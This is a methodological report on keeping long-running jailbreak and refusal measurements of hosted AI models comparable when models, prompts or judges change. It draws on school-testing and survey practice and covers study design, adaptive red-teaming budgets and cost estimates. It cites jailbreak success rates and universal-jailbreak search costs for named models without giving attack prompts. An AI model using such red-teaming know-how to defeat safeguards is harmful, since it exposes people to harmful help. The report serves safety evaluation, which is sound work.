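When NAEP next overhauled its long-term test, in 2004, it compared the old and new versions before relying on the new one. The new version replaced outdated reading passages and put only one subject in each booklet. The mathematics test no longer offered "I don't know" as an answer or used an audio tape to pace pupils. For the first time in this series, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English could get accommodations (changes to the usual testing conditions).

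NAEP randomly assigned pupils to the old or the new test. About 14,000 pupils took the old test in each subject, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test. NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes how it then linked the scores:

1. It set aside the results of pupils who had received accommodations.
2. It adjusted the new scale so that the remaining pupils had the same average score on both tests.
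3. It put the other pupils back and recalculated the averages.

| Average score | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, age 9 | 219 | 216 |
| Reading, age 13 | 259 | 257 |
| Reading, age 17 | 285 | 283 |
| Mathematics, age 9 | 241 | 239 |
| Mathematics, age 13 | 281 | 279 |
| Mathematics, age 17 | 307 | 305 |

Only the difference in reading at age 9 was statistically significant. The *2004 Bridge Study*, a summary from NCES, the federal agency that runs the assessment, attributes the differences solely to including more pupils. This follows from the method, because NAEP had already made the two formats' averages equal for everyone else, which removed any effect of the new format on the average score. The small gaps therefore don't show that the new format was as easy as the old one.

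They do show how much the wider group of pupils lowered the average. NAEP also compared results for boys and girls, racial and ethnic groups, regions and types of school. These comparisons tested the link better, because they would still have revealed a format that was harder only for some groups. NAEP found only a few significant differences, such as a 4-point gap for 9-year-old boys in both subjects, and concluded that the trend could continue.

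The new test kept some old questions, but because of the random assignment, the link also didn't depend on each one staying equally difficult. NAEP matched the scales using the average scores of two comparable groups, so if the new booklets made an old question harder, the adjustment would allow for it, at least on average.

### The same month, the same deaths or the same questions

| Method | What stays the same | What changes | Main assumption |
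|---|---|---|---|
| Price overlap | The month | The product | The price gap equals the quality gap |
| Coding deaths twice | The death certificates | The coding rules | Certificates in other years are similar |
| Anchor items | The questions | The pupils | The questions are as difficult as before |
| Bridge study | The year and, on average, the pupils | The test | The effect of the new test is similar in later years |

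These choices also determine how long an agency can wait before making the link. It can recode death certificates years later, as the US did with those from 1996, but it may never recover a missing overlap price unless the shop kept its sales records. Tests fall between these two cases. In 1988, NAEP could still give the 1984 reading test and measure the effect of the new format, but it could no longer give that test to the pupils of 1986.

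## Which of these methods carry over to hosted AI models?

Most of these methods work when testers change their own test, but they give the wrong answer when the provider changes the model. When a statistical agency changes its questionnaire, it splices the old and new series together using an estimate of the gap between them. This removes the questionnaire's effect and keeps any real change in the population. A model update is usually a real change in what is being measured, so splicing the results from before and after it would remove the change testers are trying to detect.

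Price indexes make the problem easiest to see. When a shop replaces a washing machine with a new model, statisticians treat the price gap between the two as a difference in quality and remove it, because they want to measure prices. A safety tester wants to measure the quality. Suppose a provider serves three snapshots in turn behind one alias, and the tester links each to the next by running both on the same day:

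| Attack success rate | Snapshot A | Snapshot B | Snapshot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| After linking | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The linked series would be flat whatever the provider released. A snapshot with fixed weights changes little while it is in service, so nearly all the change in the series happens when one snapshot replaces another, and linking removes that change.

### Three cases

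If only the instrument changes, the team should splice the old and new results. Suppose it replaces its judge while testing one snapshot. It runs both judges on the same answers and gets 20% from the old one and 14% from the new one. The 6-point gap comes from the change of judge, so the team can adjust its earlier results to match the new judge. This assumes the gap was about the same for the earlier answers, which may be wrong if they came from a different model.

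If only the deployed system changes, the team should report the change, mark the date and leave the scores unadjusted. An overlap, in which the team runs the same test on the old and new snapshots in the same week, is still useful because it shows how large the change was. That difference is the result, so the team shouldn't subtract it from any scores.

If the test and the AI model change together, the team can't separate their effects without an overlap, meaning results from the old test on the new model or the new test on the old model. If it has neither, it should publish two series with a gap between them. The state-space models that agencies use without an overlap would attribute a real jump between AI models to the new test. This method is safer for a pinned snapshot, where a jump on the day the team changes its judge probably comes from the judge.

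Some changes are hard to classify as a change in the system or a change in the instrument. Google's servers ignore the temperature setting for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a team that tested the previous model at temperature zero can't repeat its test exactly. If the team wants to know what customers get by default, the temperature is part of the deployed system, and the team should report the combined effect of the model and temperature changes. If it chose temperature zero as part of its test, both the system and the instrument have changed.

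In a snapshot series, the team splices the series when its own test changes and reports any other change, such as a new classifier in front of the model. When the provider retires the snapshot, the team shouldn't shift the successor's results to line up with the old series. In a current-service series, the team leaves in the jump in results each time the provider replaces the model. It splices only when the test changes, using whatever system the provider is serving that day.

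### Where testing a model is easier than surveying people

An ordinary API request carries no memory of earlier ones, so a team can send the same 200 prompts under two versions of its test and compare the results prompt by prompt. Agencies have to split their sample into random halves instead, because people remember being interviewed, and the split adds noise. Benchmarks for models can also be far longer than any person could sit through, which Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, attributes to models' "infinite stamina."

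Since one model can answer every question, researchers can link two tests by giving both to the same models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, split large benchmarks into sections and estimated the difficulty of each section's questions separately. They could then put the sections on one scale because the same models had answered all of them. They had more than 3,000 models.

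Testers can also store the answers and rescore them years later, as health statisticians can with death certificates. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR could recalculate the horizons from runs it already had. Outsiders can do the same if they have the results for each question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish them. But stored answers help only when the judge or the calculation changes. They can't show how an old model would have responded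 to a new attack.

Evaluators can also test the old and new models on the same day while the provider offers both, whereas a survey agency can't interview last year's population.

### Where it is harder

An agency can start a parallel run before a redesign because it chooses the date. A tester may learn of a model change weeks later or never, and by then the old system may be gone. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on an earlier version of its test, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It tested two others, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, just before they were retired, but could run the new tasks on them only with its old software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Models used as judges can also become unavailable. During the essay-marking study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the researchers lost access to one judge model when its provider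 restricted it to existing users.

The provider also sees the questions. Most of METR's tasks are private, so METR has to find a host that will retain none of the data before it can include an open-weight model in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Safety testers write prompts or collect them from public sources, so the prompts are rarely a random sample of anything. When an agency draws households at random from a list of the population, its margin of error applies to everyone on the list. Federiakin points out that a quality such as mathematical reasoning appears in infinitely many situations, so no set of questions can be proved to represent all of it. The same is true of willingness to help with harm. A gap between two judges or two attack methods measured on 200 prompts may therefore differ on the next 200.

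### METR's change of test

METR's move to a new version of its time-horizon test is a well-documented attempt to link two versions of an AI benchmark, though it measures capability rather than safety. The new version, 1.1, has 228 tasks where 1.0 had 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. It also replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The models were the same, so this was a change of instrument. METR's comparison gives both values for seven models:

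| Time horizon in minutes | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the weak models' horizons and raised the strong models', so the geometric mean of the seven horizons fell by only 4%. Splicing the versions with that single factor would hide these opposite changes and make the revision seem to have hardly mattered.

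Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to seven models measured on both versions:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

Here $H$ is the time horizon. If $\beta$ were 1, one constant factor would convert old horizons into new ones. Costa estimated $\beta$ at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, if one model's horizon were ten times another's on the old test, it would be about 16 times the other's on the new test.

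METR likewise found faster growth on the new test. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old test and every 131 days on the new one, though the two sets of models weren't identical. Fitting Costa's line to the seven pairs in the table above gives a slope of 1.26, with an interval of about 1.08 to 1.45. The March correction may explain why Costa's slope is lower, since Costa used August data and the correction reduced recent models' horizons the most.

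The result depends heavily on GPT-4. Without its two versions, the slope from the table falls to 1.03, and with only five models left, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. Costa dropped one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but each of those fits still included at least one version of GPT-4. Another reason for caution is that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so a small difference in GPT-4's performance could greatly change its time horizon.

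Seven models are also too few to measure the slope precisely. Costa estimates that the slope would have to differ from 1 by at least about 25% for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 common systems, or about 23 if the estimate is based on a second comparison, between the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both estimates assume the same noise and spread of scores, so fewer systems could be enough if they were chosen across the full range of scores.

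The MMLU comparison also shows how much the choice of scale matters for percentages, such as refusal and jailbreak rates. With the same six models, Costa got a slope of 0.976 after converting the scores to log-odds and 1.984 after taking plain logarithms. The log-odds slope is close to 1, which suggests that a constant shift links the tests, but the slope from plain logarithms rules that out.

METR had changed the tasks and the software together, so it ran some models on other combinations of the two. For o3 it had all four:

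| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New software | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The total change is 25 minutes. If the software changes first, the software accounts for −16 minutes and the tasks for +41. If the tasks change first, the tasks account for +22 minutes and the software for +3. The difference may be chance, since each of these horizons has an interval more than 100 minutes wide. Across all the models it compared, METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the change. A team whose judge changes in the same week as the provider's model needs the same four measurements, with the old and new models in place of the old and new software.

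METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it added their old results directly to the new trend. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both the old and new trends. This is weak evidence that the two versions match, because both trends share those three early points.

Some errors matter much less for a trend than for a level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the growth rate. METR's new tasks affected the horizons of weak and strong models differently, so their effect didn't cancel.

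METR will probably need another link soon. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Linking benchmarks through anchor items

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapt the anchor items of school testing to AI benchmarks. In their statistical model, the probability that an AI model answers question $i$ correctly is

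$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i \cdot \theta + d_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is a list of the model's abilities, $a_i$ is how much the question depends on each one, and $d_i$ reflects how easy it is. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate $a_i$ and $d_i$ for the first set of questions from the answers of many reference models.
2. Group similar questions and keep the most representative one from each group as an anchor.
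3. When a new set arrives, estimate its values while holding those of the old anchors fixed.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, and predict its score on everything else.

Keeping the same anchors keeps the scale fixed, so earlier models' results stay comparable without retesting. In trials with about 400 models, 100 anchors per dataset predicted full scores to within 2 or 3 percentage points. But on one of the two benchmark collections, the method was unstable with 25 reference models and needed about 100, which is more than a team testing a handful of hosted models can supply.

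The trials also only simulated the passage of time, by adding existing datasets in random order, so they don't show whether anchors keep their difficulty as developers train new models.

To track safety on a common scale, a team also has to decide what that scale measures. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. A single scale explained 47% of the variation between models, while three scales, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal. If a team replaced some harmful requests with harmless lookalikes and linked the old and new versions of the test on one scale, it would be combining results that tend to move in opposite directions.

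Anchors must also be items that some models pass and others fail. A request that every current system refuses no longer helps to compare them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and generates new items when a model falls outside the range the anchors cover.

### Do anchors wear out when models train on them?

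*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that human testing programmes limit how often each question appears, because a question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. The same risk is a serious objection to safety anchors, because developers can train their models against known jailbreaks.

Suppose a team's attacks work 20% of the time in the first year. The developer then trains the model against those attacks and nothing else. In the second year the old attacks work 5% of the time, and a fresh set, as strong as the old ones were when new, works 20% of the time. If the team uses the old attacks as anchors, it assumes they are as strong as ever. It would therefore attribute their lower success rate to a safer model and conclude that the fresh attacks are unusually powerful. On the old scale, the success rate would appear to have dropped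 from 20% to 5%, although an attacker with new ideas does as well as before. As with school tests, the estimated linking error does not reflect a shift that all the anchors share.

The objection doesn't apply when a team links two judges, because the anchors are then stored answers, which later training of the tested model can't change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading a judge to a newer version shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and regrading 20 fixed essays caught four of the five shifts the researchers found.

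The team can also link old and new attacks by running both on one system on the same day. This measures the difference in strength between them on that system, without assuming that either keeps its strength over time. The team has to measure the difference again for the next model, because the developer may have trained that model on the old attacks.

The anchors also don't all have to stay exactly the same. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) calls exact stability unrealistic and unnecessary for a valid comparison. If only a few anchors have changed, they will stand out from the rest. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions that are unusually easy or hard for one developer's models. A similar check could reveal a jailbreak that only one company had blocked, but not one that every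 company had blocked.

A team can check its public anchors as a group for wear by comparing them with private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced almost all of that drop to a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, a kind of work Opus 4.6 seems to do well in general. Anthropic also said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, so the drop may not be a sign of wear. A gap between public and private prompts is good evidence of wear only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

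Another approach is to equalize models' exposure to a benchmark by giving each the same training on it before testing, as in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). This doesn't suit tracking the safety of hosted models over time, because outsiders usually can't retrain them, and a retrained model would no longer be the one the public uses.

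The objection therefore holds for published jailbreaks, which can't by themselves link one generation of models to the next. But they are worth running, because they show whether attacks that anyone can look up still work on the current service.

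## How should a long-running study of jailbreaks and refusals collect its data?

A long-running study should keep most of its prompts fixed, replace the rest a few at a time, save every response, and test old and new models side by side whenever possible. It also needs procedures ready for when a provider changes or retires a model, because researchers may have only weeks to act. Research groups have used several of these methods on AI models. The others are proposals that borrow from household surveys and school tests.

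### Writing down what the rate means

Before sending any requests, the team should define the rate it wants to estimate in a sentence such as this:

> We measure the share of requests on our list of fraud, hacking and weapons topics for which an ordinary paying developer, using the provider's API with default settings, gets materially harmful help in one attempt.

A second sentence should define over-refusal in the same way, for harmless requests on the same topics.

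The words "ordinary paying developer" matter because some customers get a different system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, verified security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, so a team with that access would measure a more permissive service. The product also matters because API customers get answers from a fallback model only if they set this up themselves. A flagged request therefore counts as a refusal under the definition above.

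The team should also publish the code that turns individual verdicts into a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, is clearer because it labels its chemical and biological results as the chance of a break within one attempt.

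### Core, rotating and reserve prompts

The fixed core might pair each of 400 harmful requests with a harmless one, for 800 prompts in total. A request for help breaking into someone else's email account could be paired with one for help recovering your own. If a new filter blocks both, the team will see over-refusal rise along with safety. RefusalBench used the same idea, with sets of three prompts, to compare Claude versions in a single month. A long-running study would repeat the comparison every month with the same wording.

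Fixed prompts become less informative as developers learn to handle them, so the team also runs a rotating set of 200, in four groups of 50. Every three months it retires the oldest group and adds a new one. The Dutch labour survey replaces households in a similar way. At each changeover, the team measures the change on the 150 prompts that stay in the set. Before adding new prompts, it can test them on a model running on its own computers, to check that they are about as difficult as the old ones without showing them to a provider.

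Finally, the team should keep 400 reserve prompts that it has never sent to any provider, chosen at random from the same pool as the core before the study starts. If a model later does much better on the core than on the reserve, the developer has probably trained on the core prompts or on similar public ones. With 400 harmful core prompts, 100 harmful reserve prompts and a true rate of 10% on both, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only 5% of the time.

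Each reserve prompt can be used only once, because the provider then has a copy. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Whether or not it trains on the prompts, the team can no longer be sure that nobody at the company has seen them. Gray Swan and MLCommons already keep test items private, and withholding some from the providers too is a stricter form of that precaution.

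### Fixed attacks and a separate search for new ones

The team picks two jailbreaks at the start, keeps them unchanged, and applies both to all 400 harmful core prompts every month. This shows whether known attacks still work. To find out what a capable attacker can do today, the team needs a separate adaptive track, in which people or programs look for new attacks within a budget set in advance.

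FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran one such search on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes an automated toolkit that combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. The researchers then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

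Dollar figures like these are hard to compare over time. If next year's Fable also withstands $14,000 of attacks, the result won't show whether it has improved. If the cost includes API fees, a price cut makes a model look easier to break, and Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. The team should therefore set its budget in requests and hours of work, and report dollars only as an extra.

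Gray Swan instead holds public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the round of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants broke any model, so a few more experts could raise the next round's rate even if the models stayed the same. Including one unchanged open-weight model in every round would help show whether the attackers had improved.

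A smaller team could give two experienced testers eight hours each and a joint limit of 1,000 requests per snapshot, three times a year. The testers would record how long they took to succeed, or that they failed within those limits. When testing two snapshots, each tester should attack them in random order, because people learn from the first one.

### Reference models run locally

Every month, the team also runs its whole test on at least two open-weight models hosted on its own computers. It keeps the weights, serving software, type of chip and any date in the system prompt the same, and uses settings that make the answers repeatable. If one of these models gives the same answers as last month but gets a different score, the judge or the scoring code has changed. If the answers change, something is wrong with the team's set-up.

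One of the two reference models should be easy to jailbreak and the other fairly resistant. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, weak models' scores fell and strong models' scores rose, which results from a single reference model might not have revealed.

A copy of the model on someone else's server isn't a good reference, because the host can change or withdraw it. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*, for example, gives customers 14 days' notice before a model is retired. Researchers have already compared commercial endpoints with local copies of the same model to find out what the endpoints were serving. Here the local model is used to check the test itself.

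Two people should also rate about 50 answers from each hosted snapshot every month to check whether the judge misgrades answers written in a new hosted model's style. Testing the judge on reference models can't detect that error.

### Checks between the monthly tests

The team runs a cheap change detector between the monthly waves. In their 23-day trial on live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They estimate that hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, though this figure comes mostly from cheap models. The team can use a detector that needs only text for hosted models whose reasoning is hidden or whose temperature settings have no effect.

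Because these detectors can miss a new safety filter, the team should also send about 20 harmless but sensitive prompts once a day. Prompts that the model refuses about half the time work best, since a small change is more likely to show there than on a prompt it always answers. This proposed check can't detect a change that affects only plainly harmful requests, but it is less likely to get the account blocked than sending such requests would be.

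The team should save every response from the daily checks as well as the monthly tests. Dai and colleagues ran an old version of OpenAI's moderation classifier on the inputs from an earlier study, and the results matched the ones that study had saved. This let them add a point for July 2024 to a series they began a year later.

### Testing two versions on the same day

While the old and new versions are both available, the team should send each prompt to both within a few minutes, choosing at random which version receives it first. It should also shuffle the prompts and spread them over different times of day. A busy hour or an account problem will then affect both versions about equally, but a fault on only one version's servers will still distort the comparison.

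Testing one version after the other is riskier because a round of queries can take a long time. Each of AI Watchman's rounds took about ten days. It also queried DeepSeek only between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, when queries cost less, so those results might not hold at other hours.

Repeated attempts also need to be more than an hour apart if the study turns on Anthropic's server-side fallback. After a classifier declines a request, the API may send later requests from the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic says it recognises the conversation from its content, so an identical prompt sent a few minutes later might never reach the model under test.

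Sending requests in batches costs half as much at OpenAI, but it can change what a team measures. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, ignores fallback models in batch mode, according to the *Fallbacks* section of its documentation. A team should therefore choose batch or ordinary requests at the start and keep to that choice.

### What to record for each request

| Record | Details |
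|---|---|
| Test item | Prompt and attack versions, attempt number |
| Model | Identifier requested, identifier returned, any fallback |
| Place and time | Product, host, region, account, time in UTC |
| Set-up | All settings, full system prompt, software version |
| Outcome | Status code, refusal code and category, complete raw response |
| Score | Judge version, its instructions, its verdict, any human rating |

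Data-collection scripts can easily miss refusals. They have to recognize both the normal-looking responses that Anthropic's classifiers return and refusals sent as error codes. GPT-5 returned some refusals under code 400, which normally means that a request is faulty, and Dai and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's documentation. DeepSeek also used code 400 for refusals, labelling correctly written requests as invalid. A script that discards "faulty" requests would therefore remove refusals the study is meant to count.

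Testing software can also make refusals hard to distinguish from failures. By default, Inspect sends refusals to be scored, and they typically get zero, the same as failed attempts. When a fallback model answers, UK AISI's documentation says the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but the example response in Anthropic's documentation includes the reason. A team that saves the raw response can check whether the reason is there.

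The study should record which product it tested, because one name can cover two models at the same time. In August 2026, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work still used July's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The study should also record the date, because the identifier alone might not distinguish a model from a later version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives the default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`, with no date.

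Even a complete record can miss a safeguard if the provider hides it from users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from the users it affected, then apologised and made it visible. The safeguard restricted help with developing frontier AI models.

### Changing the judge

SpeechMap, a project that tests whether models will write contentious speech on request, has shown how to replace a judge in a running study. It switched from GPT-4o to Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money, and had the new judge rescore 569,000 stored responses from 269 models. The overall share of responses that fully complied went from 63.76% to 63.62%.

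Scores for individual models changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini gained 10.6 points, while Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5.9. If SpeechMap had changed judges when a new Claude model came out, without rescoring the old answers, part of the difference between the old and new models' scores would have come from the judge.

SpeechMap kept all the old verdicts and published the comparison, but people reviewed only 60 responses on which other AI judges broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, so they wouldn't have found errors that all the judges shared. The project also wanted a new judge that wouldn't change the overall scores much. That avoids a large jump in the series, but it favours judges that make the same mistakes as the old one.

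To find out which judge is right, the team needs double scoring, in which both judges and human raters score the same bridge sample:

1. The new judge rescores all the stored responses, and the team keeps the old verdicts.
2. The team draws a bridge sample of about 600 responses, with 200 from the old snapshot, 200 from the new one and 100 from each of two reference models. It includes extra cases where the judges disagree and records how it sampled them, so that it can correct for this later.
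3. Two people rate each response without seeing the model's name, the date or either judge's verdict. A third settles disagreements.
4. The team calculates each judge's misses and false alarms separately for each model.
5. Both judges score the next three monthly waves, if the old judge is still available.

Raters should see old and new answers in mixed order, so that if they gradually become stricter, the change affects both snapshots equally. The team also needs a separate error rate for each model, because a judge can do well on average and still misread one model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

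### When the provider changes or retires a model

**When the provider announces a new snapshot**, the team runs the full test on both versions, as described above, in every monthly wave until the old one disappears. It postpones any change to the judge or prompts. It shouldn't take the old model's score from the provider's launch report. In its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says the figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, which may not be the versions the team tested.

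Sometimes a provider announces a change but offers no way to request the old version, as Anthropic did when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. The team should then repeat its full test immediately and compare the result with the last wave before the change.

If the team suspects that the provider has changed the model without announcing it, it first checks its own software, the reference models and the provider's changelog. If the signs of a change persist for a few days, the team repeats the whole monthly test. Retesting only the prompts whose responses seemed to change would be misleading, because some of those responses will have changed by chance and will probably change back.

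The team then repeats a few prompts many times, as Dai and colleagues did for abortion. It includes a control prompt that should never cause a refusal. It also sends 20 harmful prompts an extra ten times each in every regular wave, so that it has equally precise figures from before any change. The team marks the date of the alarm as a possible break and treats the cause as unknown until it has evidence.

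When a provider announces a model's retirement, the team begins its final tests that week. Anthropic, for example, announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, which left time for only two or three monthly waves. The team runs an extra full wave on the old and new snapshots, gives its adaptive testers a last session with both, and tries any new prompts or attacks it expects to use the following year.

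A second team that wants to check the results should get access to the model early. Anthropic closes deprecated models to new customers, according to endoflife.date, which tracks product retirements.

### A one-year example

Suppose a team starts testing snapshot A in January. In April, an alarm goes off and the team repeats one wave. The provider releases snapshot B on 1 June, and on 2 July gives 60 days' notice that it will retire A on 31 August. In October, the team replaces its judge.

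Each monthly wave has 2,000 requests per snapshot:

- 800 core prompts, sent once each
- 800 attacks, from two fixed jailbreaks applied to the 400 harmful core prompts
- 200 rotating prompts
- 200 repeats, from 20 harmful prompts sent ten more times each

| Requests to the hosted model | Number |
|---|---|
| Monthly waves (8 for A, 7 for B) | 30,000 |
| Repeat wave after the April alarm | 2,000 |
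| Extra August wave on both snapshots | 4,000 |
| Adaptive testing in March (A), July (A and B) and November (B) | 4,000 |
| Half the reserve prompts, sent to B in December | 200 |
| 20 sensitive prompts a day per snapshot | 9,140 |
| **Total** | **49,340** |

The change detector would add thousands of very short requests, which should cost little. The two reference models would answer another 48,000 requests on the team's own computers.

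The next table is based on ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic prices and an average of 300 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens (including any reasoning) per request.

| Model tested | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $523 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,092 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $2,615 |

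Output length affects the cost most. If answers averaged 3,000 tokens, testing GPT-6 Astra would cost about $7,500. At the original length, using batch requests for the monthly waves would save about $800, because OpenAI prices them at half the standard rate. Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the model produces no output, but not for cybersecurity refusals.

Scoring all 97,340 hosted and local responses once would cost about $390, if the judge costs as much as GPT-6 Sol and each verdict takes 1,500 input and 100 output tokens. Changing the judge adds about $380, because the new judge has to rescore 76,300 responses from January to September and both judges score the last three waves.

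Human labor would cost more than the models. At two minutes per rating, two raters would need 40 hours for the bridge sample and 50 hours for the monthly checks, and the adaptive testers would need 64 hours. At $50 an hour, this labor would cost $7,700, more than twice the cost of testing and judging GPT-6 Astra. These figures exclude the local computers and the time spent writing prompts and software, which could easily cost more than everything else in the first year.

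### A version for a small team

Each month, a small team could run 100 harmful prompts, their 100 harmless partners, and the harmful prompts again with one fixed jailbreak, for a total of 300 requests per snapshot. A year in which two snapshots overlap for three months would take 4,500 requests, which would cost about $240 on GPT-6 Astra or about $48 on GPT-6 Sol.

A smaller version of the study could leave out the rotating prompts, the daily checks and the adaptive track, and refer to published red-teaming results for newer attacks. It should still save the raw responses, run one local reference model, and keep 50 pairs of prompts in reserve. Two people could rate 50 answers every three months, and more when the judge changes.

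The savings make the results less precise. With 100 harmful prompts and an attack success rate of 20%, the standard error of a single month's result is 4 percentage points. The team could detect a new filter that blocks most attacks, but would probably miss a gradual improvement of one or two points a year.

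## How is a trend computed across a break, and how much overlap does it need?

If a team has run its old and new tests on the same system, it can convert its earlier results to the new scale and compute one trend across the break. The conversion adds error, and keeping that error close to one percentage point takes an overlap of roughly 700 prompts.

Suppose a team tracks one hosted service with a fixed jailbreak, which succeeds on 20% of the team's harmful requests in January and 14% in June. The jailbreak is getting old, so in June the team tests it alongside a newer one, on the same system and in the same week. The newer jailbreak uses a second AI model to reword each request. After that week, the team uses only the newer one.

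| Attack success rate | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 20% | 14% | – |
| New test | – | 21% | 12% |

Comparing January's 20% with December's 12% shows a fall of 8 points. That probably understates the improvement, because the new jailbreak is stronger and would presumably have succeeded more than 20% of the time in January. The team can't run the new jailbreak on January's system, so it has to estimate the jailbreak's January success rate.

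### Three ways to estimate January

An additive splice adds June's 7-point gap to January's rate. A ratio splice multiplies January's rate by 21/14. A log-odds splice works with the odds, $p/(1-p)$, and multiplies January's odds by the ratio of the two June odds:

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.266}{0.163} \approx 0.408, \qquad \frac{0.408}{1+0.408} \approx 29\%$$

| Splice | What it assumes about the new jailbreak | January on the new scale | Fall by December |
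|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | It always adds 7 points | 27% | 15 points |
| Ratio | It always succeeds 1.5 times as often | 30% | 18 points |
| Log-odds | It always multiplies the odds by 1.63 | 29% | 17 points |

As with survey figures, the additive and ratio splices can produce impossible rates. The ratio splice also gives a different answer if the team counts failed attacks instead of successful ones. In June, 86% of attacks failed on the old test and 79% on the new one, so the ratio splice converts January's 80% failure rate to 73.5%. That implies a success rate of 26.5%, whereas splicing the success rates directly gives 30%.

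The log-odds splice avoids both problems, so it is a reasonable default for percentages. But Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that this kind of transformation can lead to extremely large adjustments for some values, and the team couldn't have computed the splice if the old jailbreak had failed on every request in June.

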